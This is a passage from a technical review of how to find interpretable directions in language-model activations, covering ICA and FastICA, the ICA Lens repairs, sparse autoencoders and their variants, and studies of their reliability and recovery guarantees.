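PCA produces uncorrelated scores, but it can impose independence only up to the second order, meaning on averages of products of two scores. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) therefore described ICA as an extension of PCA.

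In Case A, suppose that each feature is zero on 95% of tokens and is otherwise $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability, independently of the other feature. (Negative amounts of French text make little sense, but symmetric values keep the averages at zero and simplify the arithmetic.) Neuron 1 is then $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and neuron 2 is $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. The two neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA gives no basis for choosing other axes, but the neurons are still strongly dependent. Neuron 1 is non-zero on 9.6% of tokens, and neuron 2 is also non-zero on 98.7% of those tokens. If the neurons were independent, the second figure would also be 9.6%.

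### Why ICA looks for non-Gaussian scores

Checking independence directly would require estimating the joint distribution of hundreds of scores, which no realistic amount of data allows. ICA instead uses an indirect test on one score at a time. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves. A direction that mixes several sources should therefore have more Gaussian scores than one that isolates a single source, so ICA searches for the directions whose scores are least Gaussian.

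The simplest measure is excess kurtosis. For a score $y$ with average zero, it is

$$\text{kurt}(y) = \frac{E[y^4]}{(E[y^2])^2} - 3,$$

where $E$ stands for the average over tokens. A Gaussian has excess kurtosis 0. A score that is usually near zero and occasionally very large has a high positive value, and a flat distribution has a negative one.

If a source is non-zero on a share $p$ of tokens and its non-zero values all have the same size, the formula reduces to $1/p - 3$. Each source in case A is non-zero 5% of the time, so its excess kurtosis is 20 − 3 = 17. The excess kurtosis would be higher if the non-zero values varied in size, and about 15 if each feature were either present or absent, with no negative values.

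Now take a direction at an angle $t$ from the first source. Its score is $y = s_1\cos t + s_2\sin t$. For independent sources with variance one, the excess kurtosis of such a mixture is the sum of the sources' own values, each multiplied by the fourth power of its weight:

$$\text{kurt}(y) = 17\,(\cos^4 t + \sin^4 t).$$

| Angle from source 1 | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0° (source 1) | 17.0 |
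| 15° | 14.9 |
| 30° | 10.6 |
| 45° (neuron 1) | 8.5 |
| 60° | 10.6 |
| 75° | 14.9 |
| 90° (source 2) | 17.0 |

The neurons are at the lowest point of this curve. Turning the axis away from a neuron in either direction raises the kurtosis until the axis reaches one of the two sources. ICA therefore recovers "French text" and "baseball" without either being specified in advance.

The same rule implies that random directions in a large layer should look Gaussian. A direction that mixes 512 such sources in equal parts has an excess kurtosis of only 17/512, or about 0.03.

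Hyvärinen and Oja also give a more rigorous reason for using non-Gaussianity. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is, and among all distributions with the same variance the Gaussian has the most. The negentropy $J(y)$ of a score is the amount by which its entropy falls short of the Gaussian's. If the scores are uncorrelated and have variance one, then

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_n) = C - \sum_i J(y_i),$$

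where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of all dependence among the scores, and $C$ does not depend on the choice of directions. Minimising the dependence is then the same as maximising the total non-Gaussianity.

### What the data can settle

If the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine $A$ except for the order and scale of its columns. This is Comon's theorem, the starting point of *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025).

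ICA does not determine the order of the components, because the terms of a sum can be listed in any order, so they have no natural ranking, unlike principal components. It does not determine their scale either, because doubling a source and halving its column leaves $x$ unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every source a variance of one, but the sign is still arbitrary. A component that responds to baseball may have large positive scores on baseball texts in one run and large negative scores in the next, so anyone labelling it has to check the texts with the most positive scores and those with the most negative.

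Gaussian sources are a problem for ICA because two independent Gaussians with equal variance form a round cloud of points. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so ICA cannot recover the original directions from it. In the kurtosis formula above, 0 replaces 17, so the curve is flat. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because only one direction is left for it once ICA has found the others.

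The theorem mainly assumes independence, which real features of text probably violate. For instance, articles about baseball are rarely in French. How much this matters depends on the kind of dependence. If the two features in case A were each active on 5% of tokens but never on the same token, the source directions would still score 17 and the neurons only 7, so ICA would find the sources even more easily. If they were always active on the same tokens, with independent signs, the sources would still score 17 but the neurons would score 37, so ICA would return the neurons. When the model $x = As$ does not hold, ICA still finds the most non-Gaussian directions, but these may not be the ones we wanted.

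Standard ICA also cannot return more components than the space has dimensions. After a rescaling called whitening, described below, uncorrelated scores correspond to mutually perpendicular directions, and a space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ of those. (The directions can meet at other angles in the original space.) The limit is 512 for the residual stream of Pythia-70M and two for case B, which has three features in two dimensions. Overcomplete versions of ICA relax this limit but have to solve a harder problem.

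### FastICA

FastICA is the algorithm behind nearly all the work on language that follows. Its steps are:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation.
2. Whiten the data. One way is to compute the principal components and divide each one's scores by their standard deviation. The cloud of activations then has variance one in every direction, and the only thing left to find is a rotation. For a layer with 768 dimensions, this cuts the number of unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528.
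3. Rotate. Start from random directions and repeatedly update each one to make its scores less Gaussian. After each round, adjust all the directions together so that they stay at right angles. Without this adjustment, several of them could end up at the same source.
4. Stop when a further round no longer changes the directions.

With $z$ for a whitened activation and $w$ for a direction, the update in step 3 is

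$$w \leftarrow E[z\,g(w\cdot z)] - E[g'(w\cdot z)]\,w,$$

after which the algorithm rescales $w$ to length one. The function $g$ is the derivative of a contrast function $G$, which determines how the algorithm measures non-Gaussianity. Choosing $G(y) = y^4$ amounts to using kurtosis, but kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. A single token with a score of 10 adds as much to the average of $y^4$ as 10,000 tokens with a score of 1. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as $G(y) = \log\cosh y$, for which the same token counts only about as much as 21 tokens with a score of 1. The algorithm then looks for scores whose average $G$ is as far as possible from that of a Gaussian. In case A, the squared difference is 0.034 along a source and 0.018 along a neuron, so this contrast also favours the sources.

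The algorithm converges quickly, though Hyvärinen and Oja note that this speed depends on the data being a mixture of independent sources. With kurtosis as the contrast, each round in case A cubes the tangent of the angle between the current direction and the nearer source. A search that starts 30 degrees from that source is 10.9 degrees away after one round, 0.4 degrees after two and less than a ten-thousandth of a degree after three.

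The algorithm's stopping rule turned out to be important for language models. In *_fastica.py*, part of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the program takes the dot product of each direction with the same direction from the previous round. This is 1 or −1 if the direction has not moved. The program stops when every dot product is within 0.0001 of 1 or −1, meaning that each direction has turned by less than one degree. If this does not happen within 200 rounds (the default), the program issues a warning and returns the latest directions.

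### Independent components of word embeddings

Researchers applied ICA to word embeddings before anyone made it practical for the inner layers of language models. These embeddings came from methods such as word2vec, which assign each word one vector regardless of context.

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran FastICA on 300-dimensional embeddings and found that a few components were often enough to describe a word. "Ferrari", for example, scored high on one component for cars and another for Italian things. To test whether components had consistent meanings, they added an unrelated word to the five highest-scoring words on each component and calculated a ratio for how much it stood out from them. The ratio was 1.57 for ICA and 1.13 for PCA. A higher ratio means that the top words belong together more clearly.

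They also fitted ICA separately to embeddings for seven languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese. Many components matched across languages, including ones for first names, for ships and the sea, and for plants. They used translations only to match the components, not to fit them. The match was far from complete. When they used the components to translate English words into five other languages, the top answer was correct 19% of the time, compared with 85% for a method trained on translation pairs and under 1% for PCA.

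Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran a test that is more relevant to the residual stream, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary. They applied a random rotation and rescaling of the axes to each language's embeddings. ICA's accuracy barely changed, while that of a supervised method restricted to rotations fell from 85% to 19%. ICA's stability is expected in theory, because whitening undoes any invertible linear distortion except for a rotation, and ICA then finds the rotation.

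Musil and Mareček (2024) used a similar intruder test in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, with people and language models as judges of 512-dimensional embeddings. They tested both ends of every component, 1,024 ends in all. GPT-3.5 found the intruder for 467 ends of ICA components, 292 ends of the original coordinates and 274 ends of principal components. Guessing would give about 205. Most ICA components had a clear group of words at only one end, so even a perfect score for ICA would be not much more than half of the 1,024.

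About 360 of the components were one-sided in this way. Most of the others seemed to contain noise, which is unsurprising because FastICA returns as many components as the user requests, even if the data contain fewer sources. Some of the interpretable components were very narrow, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David. Musil and Mareček also combined components by multiplying each word's scores on them. The words with the highest product for a "sound" component and an "animals" component included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

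Despite their name, the independent components that ICA finds in embeddings are not fully independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measures the dependence that remains after ICA and finds that it is strongest between components with related meanings. This suggests that ICA can find meaningful directions even when its assumption of independence is only roughly true.

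### Why FastICA failed on language models

Independent components are harder to find in a layer of a language model than in a table of word embeddings. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested FastICA on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a residual stream with 768 dimensions. Liu and Han ran the model on documents from the Pile, a large text collection, and recorded one million activations at each layer. With the raw activations and the usual stopping rule, FastICA converged for only two of the 12 layers.

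They trace the failures to two main causes. The first is that some tokens have extremely large activations. A token whose activation is 50 times as long as a typical one counts 2,500 times as much in the variances used for whitening, so a handful of such tokens can determine how the algorithm rescales the whole space. The second is that the stopping rule requires every component to settle. In a layer with 768 components, even if each independently had only a 0.5% chance of still moving, all of them would have settled only about 2% of the time. A few slow or oscillating components can therefore cause the algorithm to reject a layer in which nearly all the others are stable.

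Earlier comparisons had not dealt with these problems. According to Liu and Han, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) used scikit-learn's standard implementation, run on a CPU, for their ICA baseline. If ICA does poorly in such a comparison, the reason may partly be a poor fit rather than a lack of meaningful independent components.

### How ICA Lens repaired it

Liu and Han moved the computation to graphics processors and changed the procedure in three ways.

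Before centring, they divide each activation by its length, which they call row normalisation. The activations (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8), so no token can dominate just because its activation is large. They also relax the stopping rule. If the worst component has not settled when the rounds run out, they still accept the layer if the 95th percentile of the changes is below the threshold, which means about 95% of the components have settled. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with one million activations.

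| | Every component must settle | 95% is enough if the strict rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2 | 6 |
| Normalised activations | 8 | 10 |

Together, the two changes raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of rounds from 3,492 to 2,741. Part of this gain comes from a more lenient test rather than a better fit, but normalisation alone raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8 under the strict rule.

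Normalisation helped more when there was less data. With 100,000 activations, seven layers passed the strict rule and nine passed the lenient rule, with or without normalisation. With 1,000 activations, normalisation raised the number of accepted layers from two to nine.

That last result shows why convergence doesn't establish that the components are real. With 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, there are almost as many dimensions as data points, and ICA can find directions that mainly pick out individual tokens. A direction that is active on one token in 1,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 997, whether or not the token is interesting. Hyvärinen and Oja warn of this kind of overfitting and suggest reducing the number of dimensions to prevent it. Using one million activations makes it much less likely, though a direction that responds to a few dozen unusual tokens could still have very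 high kurtosis.

As a third change, for layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and fit again, repeating this until the layer passed or the number would fall below 16. For GPT-2 Small, the possible numbers are 768, 384, 192, 96, 48 and 24. They also applied the procedure to two larger open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, where many layers passed with the full number of components and others needed fewer.

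In all three models, ICA succeeded in finding directions that were far less Gaussian than random ones. The random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero, as the central limit theorem suggests. This difference alone does not show that people can understand the ICA directions or that the models use them.

### What the repairs cost

Under the lenient rule, up to 38 components in a layer of 768 may not have converged. Liu and Han keep these components but flag them as unstable, and they avoid relying on them for conclusions that depend on convergence. They later labelled by hand a random sample drawn only from the converged components, so those results do not apply to the unstable ones.

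Row normalisation discards the length of each activation. In case A, French text scores 1 after normalisation whether its original strength was 2 or 4. Normalisation also makes each feature's score depend on the other features present. If French text and baseball are both present with strength 2, the activation (2.83, 0) becomes (1, 0), and each feature scores 0.71 instead of the 1 it would score alone. This effect should be weaker in a large layer where many features contribute to the length. But even if the original data follow $x = As$ exactly, the normalised data do not.

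This may matter less for transformers than it seems. GPT-2's blocks also rescale the residual stream before using it, so its overall length has little effect on what they compute. But the length still matters when a block adds its output, because the same addition changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. A researcher who wants to study how strongly a model represents something, or to change it by a precise amount, would have to restore the length.

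Fitting fewer components discards some directions. When 384 components are requested, the whitening step in scikit-learn's implementation keeps only the 384 principal components with the most variance, and the algorithm searches for non-Gaussian directions within them. A rare feature with a small effect on the activations could therefore be lost before the search begins, even if its scores are very non-Gaussian. Liu and Han also point out that a reduced set cannot fully rebuild the activation. Researchers can still use it to tell when a component is active, but experiments that edit a component and put the result back into the model must rely on an approximation.

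In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) applied FastICA to models that process both images and text, using the residual stream at the positions that represent parts of an image. Their stopping threshold was $10^{-10}$, a million times stricter than scikit-learn's default, and they allowed up to 10,000 rounds. When a layer still failed to converge, they used the directions from the round that changed them least. This always produces a result but, unlike Liu and Han's flags, does not identify which components are unreliable.

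They found components for object categories such as zebras and broccoli, for positions in the image and for colours. In their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, object components were more common in early layers and position components in later ones. In a check with 74 components per layer, this pattern held across five random starting points, although individual components could change between fits. This variation is consistent with Comon's theorem, which applies to ideal data and does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the solution from a finite sample. A researcher who wants to base an argument on a particular component should first check that it reappears when the fit starts from a different random point.

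## Sparse components

Sparse dictionary learning can give each of the three features in case B its own component, which standard ICA cannot do. It drops the assumption that scores are independent and instead assumes that every activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. The method has to learn both the directions and which of them each activation contains.

### From photographs to language models

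*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces the method back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who studied vision in the 1990s. They looked for a set of small image patterns that could be added together, a few at a time, to rebuild patches of natural photographs. The patterns they found resembled those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

In 2021 Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied the idea to a transformer. They learned one dictionary for the residual stream across all layers and read the tokens that most activated each direction.

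Classical dictionary learning finds the code for each activation (the list of directions present and their amounts) by repeated approximation, which is slow for billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the code in one step. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried this in a 2022 report, and two 2023 papers made SAEs the standard tool. Cunningham and colleagues applied them mainly to the residual streams of two Pythia models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied them to the hidden layer of a one-layer transformer, which had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion activations.

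### The equations

For an activation $x$, the SAE of Cunningham and colleagues computes

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $M$ is a unit-length direction, and $Mx$ contains the dot product of the activation $x$ with each direction. The bias $b$ shifts these values, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the code $c$. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each direction by its entry in $c$ and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

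The number of rows in $M$ is the dictionary size, which researchers usually give as a multiple of the layer's number of dimensions. With a multiple of 2, the dictionary for Pythia-70M's residual stream has 1,024 units.

Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, often called L1, and the researcher sets its weight $\alpha$. The goal is to have few active units, but their number changes in jumps and gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly, so the penalty uses the sum of the code instead. The directions must have length one because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making them longer and the code values smaller, without making the code sparser.

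The penalty also has the unwanted effect of making codes too small, which is called shrinkage. If an activation contains one feature with strength 1, the loss for a code of size $c$ is $(1-c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is lowest at $c = 1 - \alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best code is 0.95 instead of 1, and a feature weaker than 0.05 gets a code of zero.

The bias is useful because directions in a large dictionary overlap slightly. A unit whose direction overlaps another feature's by 0.1 scores 0.1 whenever that feature has strength 1. A bias of −0.1 removes this false response but also lowers true responses by 0.1.

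In this version the encoder and decoder share their weights, so each unit detects a feature and adds it back along the same direction. Cunningham and colleagues expected the detecting and adding directions to be nearly the same, and sharing weights halves the memory needed, but they saw some loss of performance on MLP data. Bricken and colleagues gave the encoder its own weights, so each unit has two vectors, as an ICA component does with its row of $W$ and its column of $A$.

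### Case B with a one-step encoder

Suppose training has recovered the three true directions of case B exactly, so the rows of $M$ are 120 degrees apart in a plane and match those directions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there is no bias and every active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Activation | Code | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
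| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The code is correct when one feature is active. When two are active, it contains the right features but at half their true size, because their directions have an overlap of −0.5. When three are active, it is entirely wrong, yet the squared error is zero. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a correct code, even with a perfect dictionary.

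The second and third rows fail for different reasons. No method could recover three equal features that have cancelled out, but with two features active, the information is still there. We can recover it by encoding what the first attempt left over and adding the result to the code:

$$c \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\big(c + M(x - M^{T}c)\big).$$

Starting from zero, the code becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) after the first step, which is where an SAE stops. Further steps give (0.75, 0.75, 0) and then (0.875, 0.875, 0), approaching the correct answer, (1, 1, 0).

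Separate encoder weights would not solve this, because the score along any direction in the plane depends on at least two of the three features.

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods but still preferred the single step, because it can handle very large datasets and because they worried that an iterative method might be too strong, recovering features that the model itself cannot access. An MLP neuron also applies one nonlinearity to one weighted sum, so it has the same trouble with the second row as the SAE. The argument is weaker for a deep model, which could in principle refine its estimate of the features over several layers.

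If features are rare, few tokens contain two at once, so these errors are uncommon. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that as features become extremely rare, the true directions are an optimal solution for an SAE of this simple kind, and the code matches the true strengths. When features are more common, some can vanish from the code. In the paper's example, which has the same geometry as case B, the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the code is (0.3, 0, 0). The iterative method would do better but still return (0.4, 0.2, 0), because subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged.

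The proof depends on activations almost never containing more than one feature. This is unlikely in a real layer because, although each feature may be rare, there are thousands of them. However, features also interfere with each other much less in a real layer than in a plane.

Features also have to vary separately. If features 1 and 2 were always active together with equal strength, every such activation would lie along their sum, and one unit in that direction would reconstruct it more sparsely than two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that, without further assumptions, reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

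### Variants

Most later designs change how the SAE decides which units are active. TopK has no sparsity penalty. It computes all the scores, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\hat{x} = D\,\text{TopK}(Ex + e) + d.$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are separate encoder and decoder matrices, and $e$ and $d$ are biases. The researcher chooses the number of active units directly, and there is no penalty to cause shrinkage, but interference still causes it. In case B, TopK with $k = 2$ gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for features 1 and 2, as before.

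A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active units, whether it is a full stop or a word in a dense legal sentence. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active units than others.

JumpReLU gives each unit a threshold learned during training. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.3, the scores 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.9 and 0, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −0.3 would give 0.6 and 0. But the jump has no useful gradient, so training must use an approximation.

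Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change the loss instead. The units have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors from reconstructing the activation with only the first thousand units, for example, then the first four thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. As a result, the early units tend to represent broad features and the later ones details.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the input to an MLP block and is trained to predict the block's output, $m$, so its reconstruction loss is $\|m - \hat{m}\|^2$. An SAE on the MLP output describes what the block has added to the residual stream, while a transcoder replaces the computation that produced it. This makes connections between layers easier to follow. Apart from the rescaling step, one transcoder unit's direct effect on a later one is its activity multiplied by a fixed number, the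 dot product of its decoder vector and the later unit's encoder vector. In the original model, the effect passes through all the neurons in between. But a transcoder is a separate network trained to match the block's outputs, and it may compute them differently.

### Errors, dead units and cost

No SAE reconstructs activations exactly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an explained variance of about 0.85 for a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, so the squared error is about 15% of the variance in the activations. No unit represents what is in that 15%, so it goes unlabelled. Allowing more units to be active at once reduces the error but makes each activation harder to interpret.

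The error need not spoil experiments. When Cunningham and colleagues edited a model through its SAE units, they did not put the approximation back into the model. They added only the change,

$$x' = x + \sum_{j}(\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of unit $j$, $c_j$ its current activity and $\bar{c}_j$ the desired one. The part of $x$ that the SAE missed stays in place.

Some units stop activating during training. These dead units no longer affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't update them, and that part of the dictionary goes unused. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for dead units and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. This brings units back into use but doesn't address why they died.

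A more practical objection is that training SAEs can take a lot of compute and storage. Liu and Han cite the figures for Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with tens of millions of units in total. Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Other researchers can use the collection without repeating the training, but Liu and Han point out that public SAEs cover only some of the models and layers that people want to study. A single SAE takes much less compute to train. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, using 500 million tokens.

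### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad unit with several narrow ones, which is called splitting. Cunningham and colleagues found a unit that was active only on apostrophes, though not all of them. In the same dictionary, a second unit was active on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and a third on those in words like "don't". All three can be labeled accurately, but it isn't obvious whether the model has one apostrophe feature, three, or both.

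Absorption is worse for labelling because it leaves unexplained gaps in when a unit responds. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe an example from Chanin and colleagues in which a dictionary has a general unit for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the specific unit may prevent the general one from responding.

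The sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose that "starts with L" has direction $u$, that "lion" has direction $v$ at right angles to it, and that the activation for "lion" is $u + v$. Two units pointing along $u$ and $v$ would give the code (1, 1), with a sum of 2. If the second unit points along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a code of 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. An SAE with separate encoder weights can learn to keep the first unit inactive on "lion", which makes the label "words starting with L" false for that word. This can happen only when one feature implies another, but such pairs are common in language. For example, every lion is an animal, and every French sentence is text.

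Matryoshka SAEs partly address this problem, because the early units have to work without the more specific units that would absorb them. But they don't remove every cause of missing responses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes one that doesn't involve hierarchy, in which two features point in opposite directions and the encoder passes only positive scores.

### Different seeds, different units

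If SAE units belong to the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same units. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that set their initial weights.

The order of units in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the two researchers first had to match the units of one SAE to those of the other. They used an algorithm that pairs units one-to-one and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a unit as shared only if both runs chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

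TopK SAEs with 32,768 units on an MLP output in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their units. SAEs with about 131,000 units on Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active units lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the model has many more features than the dictionary has room for, so each SAE finds a different selection of real ones. Some unshared units do look real. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. But if this were the only cause, training more SAEs should gradually produce a match for nearly every unit. Across nine seeds, about 35% of units still appeared in only one SAE, and the curve that best fitted the decline in this share levelled off above zero.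 Unshared units also had lower interpretability scores on average.

The share of units that recur across seeds depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty, found that over 90% of units were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs of this type overlap more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Transcoders also start from random weights, so their units may also vary with the seed.

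*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a reply to this line of work, estimated how likely each unit is to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable units carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions, which makes the instability less damaging for studying what drives the model's output. It is still a problem for a researcher who has found one interesting unit. They should check that the unit reappears with another seed, as they should for a single ICA component. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that the field should prioritize this kind of consistency.

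### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a good interpretability score shows that a unit reflects something the model learned. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same models with random weights. They made one version by replacing every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and another by randomising everything except the trained embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise every time the token appeared.

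For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 units, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether marked tokens fit a label. In the larger models, the random versions scored close to the trained one, and the control scored near chance. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because detection scores showed a similar pattern.

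Units from the random models tended to respond to a single token or a few. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, for example, the examples that most activated one unit all contained the word "small". A random network still gives "small" roughly the same vector each time it appears, so an SAE can find that vector and a language model can label it. The label is true, but it describes the text and the tokeniser rather than anything the model has learned. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. One in Pythia-6.9B was active on phrases about economic development.

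Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have found something of value in a trained model, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value. The conference version of their paper recommends routine comparisons with randomised models. This applies to any unit labelled in this way, including neurons and independent components. However, Heap and colleagues also note that Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random transformers, though those had only one layer.

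Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one test, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Across this and two stricter kinds of restriction, they report interpretability scores of 0.87, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts. Under the 0.8 limit, a direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a useful feature, which is far more than chance would give in a space with 2,304 dimensions, so the restricted SAEs had learned something. But their directions could not fully align with the features, and they still scored almost the same as normal SAEs, so the scores are weak evidence about whether an SAE's directions are right.

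### When recovery is possible

A real model's true features are unknown, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them. They can instead generate artificial activations from known features, and SAEs have given very different results on these depending on how many features share the space.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Average number active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues, after Sharkey and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 5 | Near-perfect recovery for a suitable range of penalties |
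| Korznikov and colleagues, all features equally common | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK recovers 99.9%; BatchTopK recovers 3 features |
| Korznikov and colleagues, some features much rarer | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK recovers 43%; three other designs recover 7–9% |

In the last row, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, so this measure did not reveal that most of the features were missing. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. This is a severe test, with one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had between 80 and 320 active units in 2,304 dimensions, or at most one for every seven, though nobody knows how many features are active there. The bias towards common features is a concern in any case, since missing a rare feature adds little to an SAE's total error.

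Theorems can say when recovery must succeed. Comon's theorem does this for ICA, but only when there are no more sources than dimensions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give a guarantee for the overcomplete case. They assume that the activations have the form

$$X = HV,$$

where each row of $X$ is one activation, each row of $V$ is the direction of one feature, and each row of $H$ holds the strengths of the features on one token. The strengths cannot be negative, and only a limited number of them can be non-zero on any token.

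Their training method controls how often each unit is active. Gradient descent updates the weights but not the biases. At regular intervals, the algorithm measures how often each unit was active on recent data. It lowers the bias of units that were active more often than a target rate and raises the bias of units that were almost never active, which also makes dead units active again. Chen and colleagues prove that a version with a single target rate recovers every feature under the assumed model and some further conditions.

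In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a unit learns a feature reliably when its rate of activity matches the feature's, an effect they call neuron resonance. Real features differ widely in how common they are, so the practical version of the method divides the units into groups with different target rates of activity. By default there are ten groups, with targets from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method rebuilt activations about as well as TopK with the same number of active units, and its units were more consistent between seeds. An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty was even more consistent in three of the four comparisons, but it rebuilt the activations less well.

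A guarantee of this kind applies to a language model only if the model's activations fit the assumptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that SAEs are built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, which is false of curved features, and that the sparsity conditions need to be checked separately for each method. Even with more data, the activations would determine the features only up to order, scale and splitting, under the definition that Chen and colleagues use. A dictionary that splits one true feature into several narrower directions that add up to it can fit the data equally well, so the theorem would not settle whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three.

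## Where independence and sparsity agree and part

ICA and sparse dictionary learning both model an activation as $x = As$, and under some conditions they are the same method. Olshausen (1996) worked out those conditions in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*.

### One model, two shortcuts

Suppose that the sources in $s$ are independent and that each has a probability density proportional to $e^{-\beta |s_i|}$. This is a sparse prior, with a peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Suppose also that $x$ is $As$ plus a little Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Apart from a constant and an overall factor, the negative logarithm of the joint probability of $x$ and $s$ is then

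$$\|x - As\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |s_i|, \qquad \alpha = 2\sigma^2\beta.$$

This has the same form as the SAE loss. The penalty is a sum with one term per unit because independence makes the prior a product with one factor per source. Training with an L1 penalty therefore amounts to assuming independent sources, at least as a starting point.

To find the best directions, we would have to add up the probability of each activation over every possible $s$, which is impractical for a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field's algorithm considers only the most probable $s$ for each activation. Infomax, the ICA algorithm of Bell and Sejnowski, takes a different shortcut. It assumes that there is no noise and that $A$ is square and invertible, so only $s = Wx$ can have produced $x$. With the same prior, the quantity to minimise, averaged over all activations, is

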